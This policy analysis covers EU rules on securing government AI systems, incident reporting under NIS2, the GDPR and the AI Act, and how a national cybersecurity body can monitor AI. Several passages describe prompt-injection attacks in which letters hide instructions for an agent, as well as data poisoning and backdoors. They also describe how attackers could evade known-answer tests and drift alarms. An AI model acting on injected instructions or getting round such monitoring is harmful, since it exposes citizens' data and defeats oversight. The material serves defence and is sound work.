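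A customer also becomes a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Installing a security patch would rarely qualify. Fine-tuning a purchased eligibility-scoring model on thousands of local case files might qualify, because it could alter the model's accuracy and resistance to poisoning. Replacing the language model inside a high-risk system could also qualify, unless the provider had assessed the replacement in advance.

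Public bodies are at greater risk of unintentionally becoming providers when they give an AI system a new purpose. If a municipality buys a general writing assistant and sets it up to rank applications for housing support, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it did not build the model and cannot inspect it. It is less clear what happens if one caseworker, without permission, asks the assistant whether an applicant qualifies. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

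The original provider must normally give the new one documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. But under the European Union's amending regulation, this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The municipality would then have to fulfil all the duties of a provider with little of the information it needs.

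A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models or components to have a written agreement. The municipality could rely on that rule, and suppliers can now be fined for breaking it, but the municipality would be in a much stronger position if it negotiated the agreement before buying.

### Registration in the EU database

The act creates an EU database of high-risk systems. Providers must register Annex III systems before putting them on the market or into service, and public authorities must register their use of them. If an authority finds that a system it plans to use is not in the database, it must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. Police, border and asylum authorities register in a section that the public cannot see.

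Providers that claim an exemption under Article 6(3) must also register. The European Union kept this duty in 2026 but reduced the information they have to submit. Providers still have to name the exemption they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the member states where the system is available. They must document their full assessment and give it to a national authority on request.

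The shorter entry saves the provider little work, because the provider has to write the assessment anyway. It also makes the database less useful to outsiders, who can see which exemption a provider claims but not why. A national cybersecurity body would have to find out some other way whether anyone in its country used an exempt system. The database will not list KI-SUN or the tax agent if they are outside Annex III, so it cannot replace a government's own inventory.

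### The new dates

| Systems | Date of compliance |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems, such as a benefits score | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older components of the large EU databases in Annex X, such as the visa system | 31 December 2030 |

The first three dates are in the official text of the European Union's amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The regulation delayed the original date for Annex III systems, 2 August 2026, by 16 months and the original date for regulated products, 2 August 2027, by 12 months. The last date comes from the European Commission's draft guidelines and applies to components in service before 2 August 2027.

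A system counts as older if it was on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply to it, which for Annex III systems now means before 2 December 2027. An older system has to comply early only if its design changes significantly. An authority that starts using a benefits score on 1 December 2027 could therefore run it for 32 months before Article 15 applied. Further copies of the same model are treated the same way as long as the design stays unchanged.

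This rule gives an authority with an old, insecure system a reason to postpone a redesign until 2030, because the redesign would make all the duties apply at once. Ordinary patches should not count as significant changes, but replacing a vulnerable model might.

The European Union justifies the delay by saying that standards and guidance were late and that member states were slow to set up their supervisory bodies. It argues that without all three, compliance would cost much more and countries would interpret the rules differently. The record supports the claims about guidance and standards. The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to publish its guidelines on classification, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. The draft cybersecurity standard was still out for comment weeks before the original compliance deadline.

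The case against the delay is that Article 15 never required providers to use a standard. An office can keep logs, appoint trained people to oversee a system and follow its instructions without a standard. Postponing these duties also delays the evidence that governments lack, because a CSIRT cannot search for past attacks if the office kept no logs. Authorities continue to introduce new systems, and any that go into use before December 2027 may not have to comply until 2030.

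The delay is therefore easier to defend for technical testing and documentation than for logs and human oversight. The legislators could have brought the simpler duties into force first, but they postponed all the duties together. Public bodies can still start earlier, and an authority that buys a system in 2027 would do well to require compliance in the contract.

### The draft standard for AI cybersecurity

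The standard in preparation is prEN 18282. CEN-CENELEC, which unites two European standards organisations, wrote it at the Commission's request to give providers a practical way to meet Article 15(5). It is voluntary, and providers can also apply it to systems that are not high-risk, such as the tax agent.

The provider first describes what the system does, where it runs and which parts need protection. It then identifies weaknesses specific to AI, looks for threats that could exploit them and decides which of the resulting risks are relevant. It selects measures only after this analysis, then tests them and documents the results. This order ties every measure to a weakness and a threat, so buying a filter without doing the analysis is not enough.

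The draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15(5). Control here means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time. The examples in the table are illustrations for a benefits office and do not come from the standard.

| Step | Falsified audits in the training data | Instructions hidden in an application |
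|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Limit who can record audit results | Accept only forms with fixed choices |
| Detect | Have a second inspector repeat some audits | Alert staff when the agent opens an unrelated file |
| Respond | Stop using the score | Suspend the agent and process applications by hand |
| Resolve | Correct the audits and retrain the model | Reverse the agent's changes and remove the document |
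| Control | Continue to choose some households at random | Give the agent access to one applicant's file at a time |

A separate chapter on testing covers the events in a system's life that should trigger a test, and tests for poisoning, evasion, confidentiality and the exploitation of flaws in the model. It also covers combined exercises in which testers act as attackers, and criteria for accepting the results. One clause covers assumptions about what the attacker knows.

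The clause on threats to generative models, including language models, takes up only about one of the document's more than 50 pages, although prompt injection is the main weakness of most government AI assistants. The other clauses also apply to language models, but providers of AI agents will probably need more detailed guidance.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, excludes conventional security, such as patching servers and protecting passwords. CEN-CENELEC leaves these to existing standards, which avoids duplication. But the known attacks on AI infrastructure, such as those on the computing framework Ray, used conventional flaws. A provider could follow every clause of the draft and still lose its data through an unpatched server. The draft does cover one borderline case, malicious code that runs when someone loads a model file, which CEN-CENELEC defines as an attack on the AI system.

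The draft also allows a provider to replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if it justifies that measure in the technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because no known training method or filter reliably stops prompt injection, and a rigid list would soon be out of date. But providers may call a technique unattainable when it is only expensive. Since most providers assess themselves, an outsider may not read the justification until something has gone wrong. Public buyers could ask to see it before signing a contract.

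The public enquiry on the draft ended on 14 July 2026 in Lithuania, according to CEN-CENELEC's project entry there, and on 15 July in Germany, according to the German standards body's listing. The next main step is a formal vote. As of June, CEN-CENELEC planned to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, which would leave providers less than 11 months before the Annex III date.

Under Article 40, a provider that follows the published standard will be presumed to comply only once the Commission has also published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption will apply only to the requirements that the standard covers. If the standard is late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications.

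The standard also depends on others. It supplies methods for finding AI-specific risks but not a complete risk management system. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went out for comment at the same time, covers that system. CEN-CENELEC is further ahead with a third standard, on quality management, and closed the formal vote on it in June 2026.

### Credit for other security rules

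A provider can also meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. A new paragraph in Article 42 treats a high-risk system covered by that law as compliant if the product and the manufacturer's processes fulfil the law's essential requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show that the product reaches the level of protection in Article 15, which requires more than patches and passwords.

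This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 amending regulation repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. It saves a software company from proving the same thing twice. It does little for an authority that builds a score only for its own use, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products supplied commercially. The AI Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy, logs and human oversight, still apply.

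Article 42 also presumes that a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme meets the requirements of Article 15 that the certificate covers, provided that the Official Journal has published the reference. A certificate for a cloud service might show that the servers are well protected, but it would not cover poisoned training data or an agent with excessive permissions. Buyers should ask which product, version and threats the certificate covers.

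### Duties on the developers of the largest models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, whether or not their customers use the models for high-risk purposes. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

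These duties help authorities that rent a model, because they make it less likely that someone will steal or alter the model's parameters while the developer holds them. They do not cover what the authority connects to the model, so a developer could comply with Article 55 even if a tax office's agent, built on the developer's model, had far more permissions than it needed.

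## Who must be told when a government AI system is attacked?

An authority that discovers an attack on one of its AI systems may have to report it under NIS2, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The reports go to different offices and are due at different times. NIS2 also requires many public bodies to protect AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk.

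### Which public bodies NIS2 covers

NIS2 covers central government bodies of any size. It covers a regional body if a risk assessment finds that disrupting its services could significantly affect critical social or economic activities. Each member state decides whether to include local authorities. Germany's NIS2 act, in force since December 2025, covers the federal administration but not municipal offices, such as those that tested AI agents.

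The directive's definition of public administration leaves out courts, parliaments and central banks. To be covered, a body must also be able to make decisions that affect people's rights when persons, goods, services or capital cross borders. A national benefits authority probably meets this condition, because it decides claims from people who have moved from other member states.

NIS2 does not apply to bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Its recitals limit this exclusion to bodies that work mainly in those areas, so a benefits authority with a small fraud unit is still covered. The AI Act's exclusion is narrower, so a police force can be outside NIS2 but still have to follow the AI Act when it uses a high-risk system. If the police leak personal data, they have 72 hours to report it under a separate directive on data protection in law enforcement,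 the same deadline that other authorities have under the GDPR.

Because NIS2 is a directive, it binds an authority only through national law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass that law. In November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27, and in May 2025 it formally warned 19 that had still not reported full transposition. An authority should read its national act first, since member states may set stricter rules than the directive. The rules may change, because the Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) refers to a separate proposal to amend NIS2, including its scope, its definitions and the reporting of ransomware.

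### Security duties that do not depend on risk class

Article 21 of NIS2 requires a covered body to take appropriate and proportionate measures to protect the network and information systems it uses for its work. These include any device that processes digital data automatically under a program, whatever the body uses it for. KI-SUN, the Austrian assistant for personnel software, and the hypothetical tax agent run on such devices, so the article applies to them even though neither is likely to be high-risk.

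The article lists ten minimum measures. An office that ran the tax agent could apply five of them like this:

- Access control: restrict the agent's account to the records it needs.
- Supply chain security: examine the weaknesses of each direct supplier, such as the company that hosts the language model.
- Secure purchasing, development and maintenance: test the agent before buying it and again when the model changes.
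- Incident handling: decide in advance who may switch the agent off.
- Business continuity: make sure that staff can answer letters without it.

None of the ten measures mentions AI. An office could have strong passwords, good backups and trained staff without testing its AI agent with a letter that contains hidden instructions. An inspector would then have to rely on the general duty to argue that this was inadequate. Article 15 of the AI Act is more useful here because it names attacks such as data poisoning, but it applies to far fewer systems.

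NIS2 also requires an organisation's management to approve its security measures, oversee them and take training. A director who approves giving an AI agent access to five million records therefore shares responsibility for that decision with the IT department.

### The reports compared

| | NIS2, Article 23 | GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the body, or considerable damage to others | A security breach that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | An incident or malfunction of a high-risk AI system that leads to serious harm |
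| Sender | The body that NIS2 covers | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | The provider |
| Recipient | The CSIRT or the national NIS2 authority | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred |
| Deadline | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | 72 hours for the authority, "without undue delay" for the people affected | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for a widespread infringement or grave disruption of critical infrastructure |

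The time limits start when someone becomes aware of the incident, which may be long after the attack. They are also maximums. The AI Act, for example, requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system probably caused the harm, even if that takes only three days.

In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all.

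The European Commission should have issued guidance on reporting serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It presented a draft and a reporting template on 26 September in *AI Act* (2025), a notice on its website. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared, so providers still have to work with the non-binding draft.

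The duty's practical starting date is also uncertain. The *Article 73* page of the act's online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives it as 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the provider of a benefits system could reasonably argue that it has nothing to report until the postponed high-risk rules apply to it, in December 2027 or, for an older system, August 2030.

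### When the AI Act report shrinks

Article 73(9) of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate reports. If the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. The European Commission's draft guidance treats the reporting duties in DORA, the financial sector's digital resilience rules, as equivalent, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

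For a public authority that has built its own system, the duties in NIS2 could be treated as equivalent, because NIS2 covers many of the same incidents and has a shorter deadline. However, a NIS2 report goes to a CSIRT, which does not check whether an AI product complies with the law.

Whether NIS2 counts as equivalent matters if, for example, criminals manipulate a benefits system so that it pays them millions. That could be serious harm to property, which a provider would normally report under the AI Act. If NIS2 does count, only the CSIRT must be told, unless the attack also breached someone's fundamental rights.

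The exemption depends on the provider's own duties, so an authority's NIS2 report does not reduce what its supplier must report. A small software company outside NIS2 must report all four kinds of harm, even when its customer has already reported the full incident to the CSIRT.

### A benefits system, hour by hour

Suppose a national benefits authority starts using a high-risk eligibility system in January 2028. A software company not covered by NIS2 developed the system and is its provider, and the authority runs it on its own servers. At 09:00 on Monday 7 February, the authority finds that an attacker has altered the model. The system has wrongly refused 400 claims, and the attacker has copied the records of 9,000 claimants, including bank details and evidence of illness.

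| Latest time | Who reports | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 7 February, immediately | Authority | The software company first, then the market surveillance authority | A serious incident in a high-risk system |
| Tuesday 8 February, 09:00 | Authority | CSIRT | Early warning that it suspects a malicious attack, and whether other countries may be affected |
| Thursday 10 February, 09:00 | Authority | CSIRT | First assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the attacker |
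| Thursday 10 February, 09:00 | Authority | Data protection authority | The kinds of data, the approximate number of people, the likely consequences and the countermeasures |
| Without undue delay | Authority | Claimants | What happened and how they can protect themselves |
| Tuesday 22 February | Software company | Market surveillance authority | Serious incident report |
| Friday 10 March | Authority | CSIRT | Final report with the probable cause, if the notification went in on 10 February |

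The first row comes from the deployer's duties under Article 26(5) of the AI Act. The provider's 15 days can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware, so a slow deployer can leave the provider with less time. If the authority waited until Friday to call the software company, the company would have 11 days left.

The authority does not have to know everything by Thursday. The GDPR lets it supply information in stages, and NIS2 requires only a first assessment by then. The company may also send an incomplete report under the AI Act and complete it later. If the attack is still going on when the final NIS2 report is due, the authority sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

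The leak fits the AI Act more easily than the refusals do. The GDPR is EU law that protects a fundamental right, so failing to secure the 9,000 records could qualify. Benefits rules are mostly national, so a wrong refusal does not automatically breach an obligation under EU law. A breach would be more likely if the altered model disadvantaged people from other member states or a particular ethnic group. Wrongly refusing money for care could also seriously harm someone's health.

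The two-day deadline probably does not apply. Even if the benefits system counts as critical infrastructure, the act requires the disruption to be both serious and irreversible, and the authority can reverse the refusals. If a claimant died after losing support and the company suspected a connection, it would have to report by Thursday 17 February, ten days after the discovery.

Some of the 400 people whose claims were refused may not be among the 9,000 whose records the attacker copied, so a letter about the leak could miss them. But a false score attached to a named person is arguably altered personal data, so the authority should consider these 400 people part of the same breach. It would need to contact them anyway to correct the decisions.

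Under the AI Act, the company must also inform the authorities before it examines the system in a way that changes it and could hide the cause of the incident, but it does not need their permission. In practice, the authority and the company should copy the altered model and the logs before anyone restores a clean version. These copies would also help the CSIRT.

The market surveillance authority then has seven days from receiving the company's report to take appropriate measures. It must notify the European Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect them. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the CSIRT. Another article requires member states to make coordination between such authorities easier, but it sets no deadline.

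If the benefits authority had built the system itself, it would be the provider and would have to send the AI Act report as well as its other reports. If the software company had based the system on its own general-purpose model, the company would report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such systems, instead of to the market surveillance authority. The AI Office passes the information to the market surveillance authority in the provider's country. If an Austrian benefits authority had an Irish supplier, the information would go to the Irish authority, and the benefits authority's own notice might be the only one that reaches the regulator in Vienna.

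### The same records leak from an assistant

Now suppose the same 9,000 records leak through an assistant that staff use to search documents. An attacker hides instructions in a letter, and the assistant puts claimants' details into a web address, as in EchoLeak. No claim is refused, and the assistant is not high-risk.

The AI Act report is no longer required, and the authority no longer has to alert the provider under Article 26. The last column of the table shows a municipality using the same assistant in a country that has not extended NIS2 to local government.

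| Who must hear of the leak | Benefits system | Assistant in central government | Assistant in a municipality outside NIS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claimants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CSIRT | Yes | Yes, if the damage is considerable | No |
| Market surveillance authority | Yes | No | No |

The claimants suffer the same loss of privacy in all three cases, but the authorities learn very different things. A data protection authority will mainly want to know whose data leaked and whether the office had protected it well enough. It may have no reason to ask whether the same letter would work against 50 other offices that use the same assistant. A CSIRT would be more likely to ask, but the municipality does not have to tell it anything.

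The municipality can still report voluntarily, because Article 30 of NIS2 allows even organisations outside the directive to notify a CSIRT of significant incidents, threats and near misses. A voluntary report of an attack on an assistant that other offices also use would probably do more good than many compulsory reports.

### What can go unreported

Failed attacks rarely have to be reported. Suppose 40 tax offices receive letters with the same hidden instruction, and their software blocks every one. No data have leaked and no high-risk system has caused harm, so neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a report. Under NIS2, this is a near miss, which offices may report voluntarily. If only two of the 40 reported it, a CSIRT could warn the rest before the attacker found wording that worked.

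A CSIRT could ask for reports only of attempts that are of a new kind or that got past at least one layer of protection. Large offices may receive thousands of suspicious messages a day, and a CSIRT could not read reports of them all.

Slow poisoning can make it unclear when the reporting deadlines start. They run from the discovery of the attack, so nobody needs to know when it began, but the discovery may be gradual. If a corrupt inspector falsifies audits over two years, a second inspector might find three odd results in March and eleven in May, and a statistician might confirm in June that these results have distorted the risk score.

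The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers an organisation aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. That suggests awareness began in May or June rather than March, although a regulator could later disagree. An office should record when it first became suspicious, what it checked and why it did or did not report. It could also send the CSIRT an early warning before it is certain, since the warning needs little detail and under NIS2 reporting an incident does not in itself increase the sender's liability.

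A supplier may also notice the attack before the office does. Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes personal data for an office must tell it of a breach without undue delay, but the law doesn't set a limit in hours. The office's 72-hour deadline for telling the data protection authority normally starts when the supplier tells the office. If the supplier waits a week, the authority may hear of the breach ten days after the supplier discovered it, even though the office met its deadline.

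Many hosting and IT service companies have their own reporting duties under NIS2, but they may report to a CSIRT in another country. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of commercial digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. This duty applies only when there is evidence of a real attack, so EchoLeak would not have triggered it, because only researchers had exploited it.

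A contract can close most of this gap. It could require the supplier to tell the office about a suspected attack within 12 hours, even if the target is another customer using the same product, and to hand over the relevant logs. Suppliers may object that early reports are often wrong, so the office could agree not to treat a false alarm as a breach of contract.

Even if every incident were reported, the reports might not show how many were attacks on government AI. NIS2 requires a final report to describe the incident and its likely cause, but the sender does not have to say whether an AI model was involved. A CSIRT could add that question to its own form without waiting for a change in EU law.

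### The plan for a single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single online entry point for incident reports, which ENISA would run. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package on data and cybersecurity rules that is separate from the one that amended the AI Act. An organisation would submit its report once, and the portal would forward it to the right national offices. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, ENISA would build the portal on the platform for the Cyber Resilience Act and test it in a pilot first.

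The Digital Omnibus proposal would leave the NIS2 triggers and deadlines as they are, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. It would make reporting simpler without obliging anyone to report more. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists the laws that the reporting portal would serve, including NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, but not the AI Act. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, asks for the AI Act to be added.

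In the benefits system example, the authority could have used the portal to report to the CSIRT and the data protection authority. It would still have had to contact the market surveillance authority separately, as would the software company. This is because the portal does not cover reports under the AI Act, which are the newest and least familiar.

Many governments opposed the portal. The Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) sets out an alternative from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, in which ENISA would run only an information website. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that opponents considered the portal too complex and a risk to national security and the security of information systems. The security concern is reasonable because a database of recent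 incidents across Europe would show an intruder which organisations were in trouble, and an outage could block reports from every country at once.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want an entry point in each country and a common information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A company with customers in 20 countries would lose much of the benefit of the original plan, but a public authority would lose little because it usually reports only in its own country.

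The European Parliament has not yet agreed its position, so negotiations with the member states cannot begin. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks after a split in the EPP, its largest political group.

The package may also change the GDPR deadline. The European Commission proposed allowing 96 hours instead of 72 and requiring reports to data protection authorities only when the risk to people is high. The member states also want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report, but the law has not yet changed, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). A higher threshold would spare offices some paperwork for minor leaks. It would also mean fewer reports about assistants in municipalities outside NIS2, where the data protection authority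 may be the only public body that hears of an attack.

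## What should a national cybersecurity body monitor, and what can it detect?

A national cybersecurity body receives incident reports only after somebody has noticed an attack. To find attacks sooner, it can monitor the threat (what attackers do elsewhere), the exposure (which authorities run which models, versions and connections) and the live systems (their logs and behaviour). It can follow the threat largely by itself, but it needs information from the authorities to track the exposure. Monitoring live systems is mostly up to the authorities and their suppliers, because a national body seldom has access to data from inside a ministry's AI assistant.

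### Following the threat

A CSIRT usually starts with intelligence reports and public vulnerability databases, which assign each software flaw a number and list the affected versions. This works for a package such as Langflow, because an office can check which version it runs and update it, but works poorly for prompt injection, a weakness that language models share and that no update removes.

The databases are also growing. An industry representative told ENISA (2026) that their organisation had about 80 numbered flaws in the first quarter of 2025 and nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026. Once it searched with the newest AI models, it found about 500 a day. A CSIRT cannot pass on every flaw, so it has to estimate which ones matter. Italy's agency, ACN, did this for 767 new vulnerabilities in 2025, according to its *Relazione annuale al Parlamento 2025* (2026).

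The main catalogue of attacks on AI is ATLAS, maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. It sorts attacks by tactic (the attacker's aim at each stage) and technique (how the attacker pursues it), and includes countermeasures and real cases. In September 2025 it contained 66 techniques, 46 more specific sub-techniques and 33 cases, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE now updates it monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). Their project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 cases, and extended the coverage of AI agents.

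MITRE grades each technique in ATLAS by the evidence for it, to help a CSIRT see which ones attackers use. A grade of "feasible", for instance, means only that the technique has worked in research. The cases in ATLAS are more persuasive. One describes an attack on a face recognition system used by a tax authority outside the United States, with losses of over $77 million, according to MITRE (2023). But ATLAS relies on people submitting cases, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

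The catalogue is more useful for deciding where to put alarms. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped the threats to the open-source agent OpenClaw onto ATLAS, then looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers depend on. A CSIRT could do the same for the hypothetical tax agent. To steal a neighbour's data through a letter, an attacker needs the agent to open a record unrelated to the sender and then send something out. Alarms on those two steps would catch many differently worded letters.

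Threat monitoring can warn authorities about a malicious software package that has already hit developers in another country, but it will miss an attack designed for a single authority and used once.

### Finding out what is exposed

When a flaw becomes public, a CSIRT needs to know who runs the affected product. It can look for them from outside by scanning internet-facing devices and services. ACN's response team, CSIRT Italia, does this continuously. In 2025 it warned owners about 31,050 devices and services with risks such as outdated software, and 28% of its 7,545 warnings went to public bodies.

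Very few of these findings concerned AI. ACN's breakdown by technology lists 23,433 under network devices but only 46 under AI and machine learning. The categories add up to about 53,000, so ACN evidently counted some devices more than once.

Italian authorities may have more vulnerable AI than this suggests. A scan can find a Langflow server that someone left open to the internet, but not an assistant on a ministry's internal network. If the ministry rents the assistant, the scan can detect only the supplier's servers.

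The alternative is to ask, and to keep the answers in an inventory. For each AI system, a useful entry would name:

- the authority, and someone who answers the phone at weekends
- the model, its version and who hosts it
- the main software components and suppliers
- the document stores it searches, and who can add to them
- the tools it can use and the records its account can open.

With such a list, a CSIRT that learns of a flaw could call the offices that run the affected product, instead of writing to every authority in the country and hoping that the right person reads the message.

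The EU database of high-risk systems leaves out most assistants and agents, and a voluntary survey would probably have gaps too, given the poor response in Ireland. ACN's NIS2 register in Italy is a more promising starting point. It lists more than 21,800 organisations, including over 300 public administrations, and they have to update their details every year. ACN could add questions about AI to that update.

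Yearly answers would go out of date quickly, though. Users of Austria's KI-SUN, for example, can switch language models at any time. Software could report versions automatically, but somebody has to install it. ACN also has a tool, used in scoring certain security-related tenders, that reads a supplier's list of components and identifies their countries of origin. The same kind of list could show which products contain a vulnerable AI library.

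An attacker could also use an inventory to find which offices run outdated models with wide permissions. The national body should keep the inventory off the public internet and let each authority see only its own entries.

### What a live system should record

Logs have to let an investigator work out afterwards what an AI system did and why. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging that went out for comment in May 2026, similarly calls for logs that let an authority or the provider verify that the system worked like the version originally supplied and stayed within its intended purpose. Its examples of events to log include changes in inputs, accuracy, security status and data integrity.

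An event can also be something that should have happened but did not, such as a nightly import of payroll data. A missed import is worth recording because an attacker might start by blocking the import to make a fraud score rely on claimants' own statements.

A scoring model and an agent need different records. The table gives examples for a benefits score and for the tax agent.

| What to record | Benefits score | Tax agent |
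|---|---|---|
| Input and origin | Each value and whether it came from the claimant, an employer or another agency | Each letter, its sender and how the office verified the sender |
| Retrieved material | The version of any outside dataset | Every passage that the search returned, and who added it |
| Actions | Which claims went to inspectors | Every tool call, including refused ones, with the record or address concerned |
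| Permissions | Which account ran the score or changed its weights | The permissions the agent used, beside those it holds |
| Version | A fingerprint of the weights | The model version, hidden instructions and tool settings |
| Output | The score, and later the inspector's finding | The draft, the caseworker's changes and whatever left the office |

With these records, an investigator could see that a letter from one citizen led the agent to open another citizen's file. If the office had kept only questions and answers, the reply would look like an unexplained mistake.

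The permissions row is useful before any attack. If the agent can open five million records but has opened only those of verified senders in three months, the office can remove the rest of its access without losing anything.

Logs do not reveal an attack by themselves, and they miss some attacks. If an inspector falsifies an audit, the log will record a false result from an authorised account. Network monitoring, which CSIRTs already know well, can fill some gaps. NCSC-IE reports that when an experimental agent began mining cryptocurrency in 2025, its developers noticed because of unusual network traffic. But network monitoring would miss data that leaves from a supplier's servers.

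### Known answers, fingerprints and drift

An office can regularly test its system with questions whose answers it knows. If the system scores households, the office could submit the same 100 invented households every night. A logistic regression always returns the same probability for the same input, so any difference means that somebody has changed the weights or the software around them. An assistant's wording varies each time, so the tester has to check the fact in the answer, such as the number of days allowed for an appeal.

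Such a test would catch a planted document that gives the wrong appeal deadline, but only if it includes a question about appeals. If the handbooks cover 1,000 topics and the attacker has falsified one, 50 randomly chosen topics have only a 5% chance of including it. Choosing questions where a wrong answer would do serious harm is better than choosing at random. The office should keep the questions confidential and change them periodically, or an attacker could learn them and falsify only other answers. The tests will also miss a backdoor that needs a secret trigger.

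An office can check the integrity of its model file by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint every day with a reference copy stored on another machine, so that an intruder would have to alter both. It can do the same for the assistant's hidden instructions, permission settings and official documents. The daily check detects overnight changes to the model's weights, but not poisoning that happened before the first fingerprint was taken. An office also cannot check the file of a model it rents.

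Drift statistics measure whether a system's inputs or outputs have shifted. Suppose a score flags 10% of the 20,000 claims it receives each week, or 2,000 on average. If claims were independent, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of:

√(20,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 42

An office could raise an alarm when the number differs from 2,000 by more than three standard deviations, falling below 1,873 or rising above 2,127. If a website sold answers that got 300 claimants past the score, the number would fall to 1,700 and set off the alarm. A group of 50 would lower it only to 1,950, which is within the normal range for a week. If the office recalculates its average from recent weeks, an attacker who makes a small change every week may never set off the alarm.

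Harmless changes, such as a new benefit rule or a seasonal rise in unemployment, also trigger the alarm. Even without them, an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off by chance about 0.27% of the time. For one statistic checked weekly, that is once every seven years, but a national body that checked five statistics for each of 1,000 systems would get 13 or 14 false alarms a week.

The national body can help with these checks without seeing citizens' data. It could write the test questions, send them to authorities and ask only for the results. Cunningham and Dotter's project has also produced playbooks for simulating prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, with code that MITRE plans to release publicly.

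### Why most alarms are false

Many offices will want software that screens every incoming document for hidden instructions. Suppose a government's agents read 100,000 documents a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If m is the number of malicious documents, b the number of harmless ones, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

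share of alarms that are real = m·d ÷ (m·d + b·f)

The detector finds 9.5 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms (1% of the 99,990 harmless requests). Only 0.94% of the alarms are real. At two minutes each, checking them would take almost 34 hours a day, and reviewers who see about a hundred false alarms for every real one will soon stop reading carefully. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds that blocking harmless requests interrupts work and reduces trust in the safeguard.

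Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly matter here, because it would catch about one more attack every two days and would not reduce the 1,000 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about one in every 10,500 harmless documents.

The table shows the effect that a second check or a narrower scope would have. With the narrower scope, the detector would scan only the 5,000 documents that reach an agent able to send or change something, which include 8 of the 10 malicious ones.

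| Arrangement | Attacks found | False alarms | Real share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all documents | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A second, equally good detector checks the flagged documents, with independent errors | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| The same, but it repeats a fifth of the first one's false alarms | 9.0 | 200 | 4% |
| One detector, narrower scope | 7.6 | 50 | 13% |
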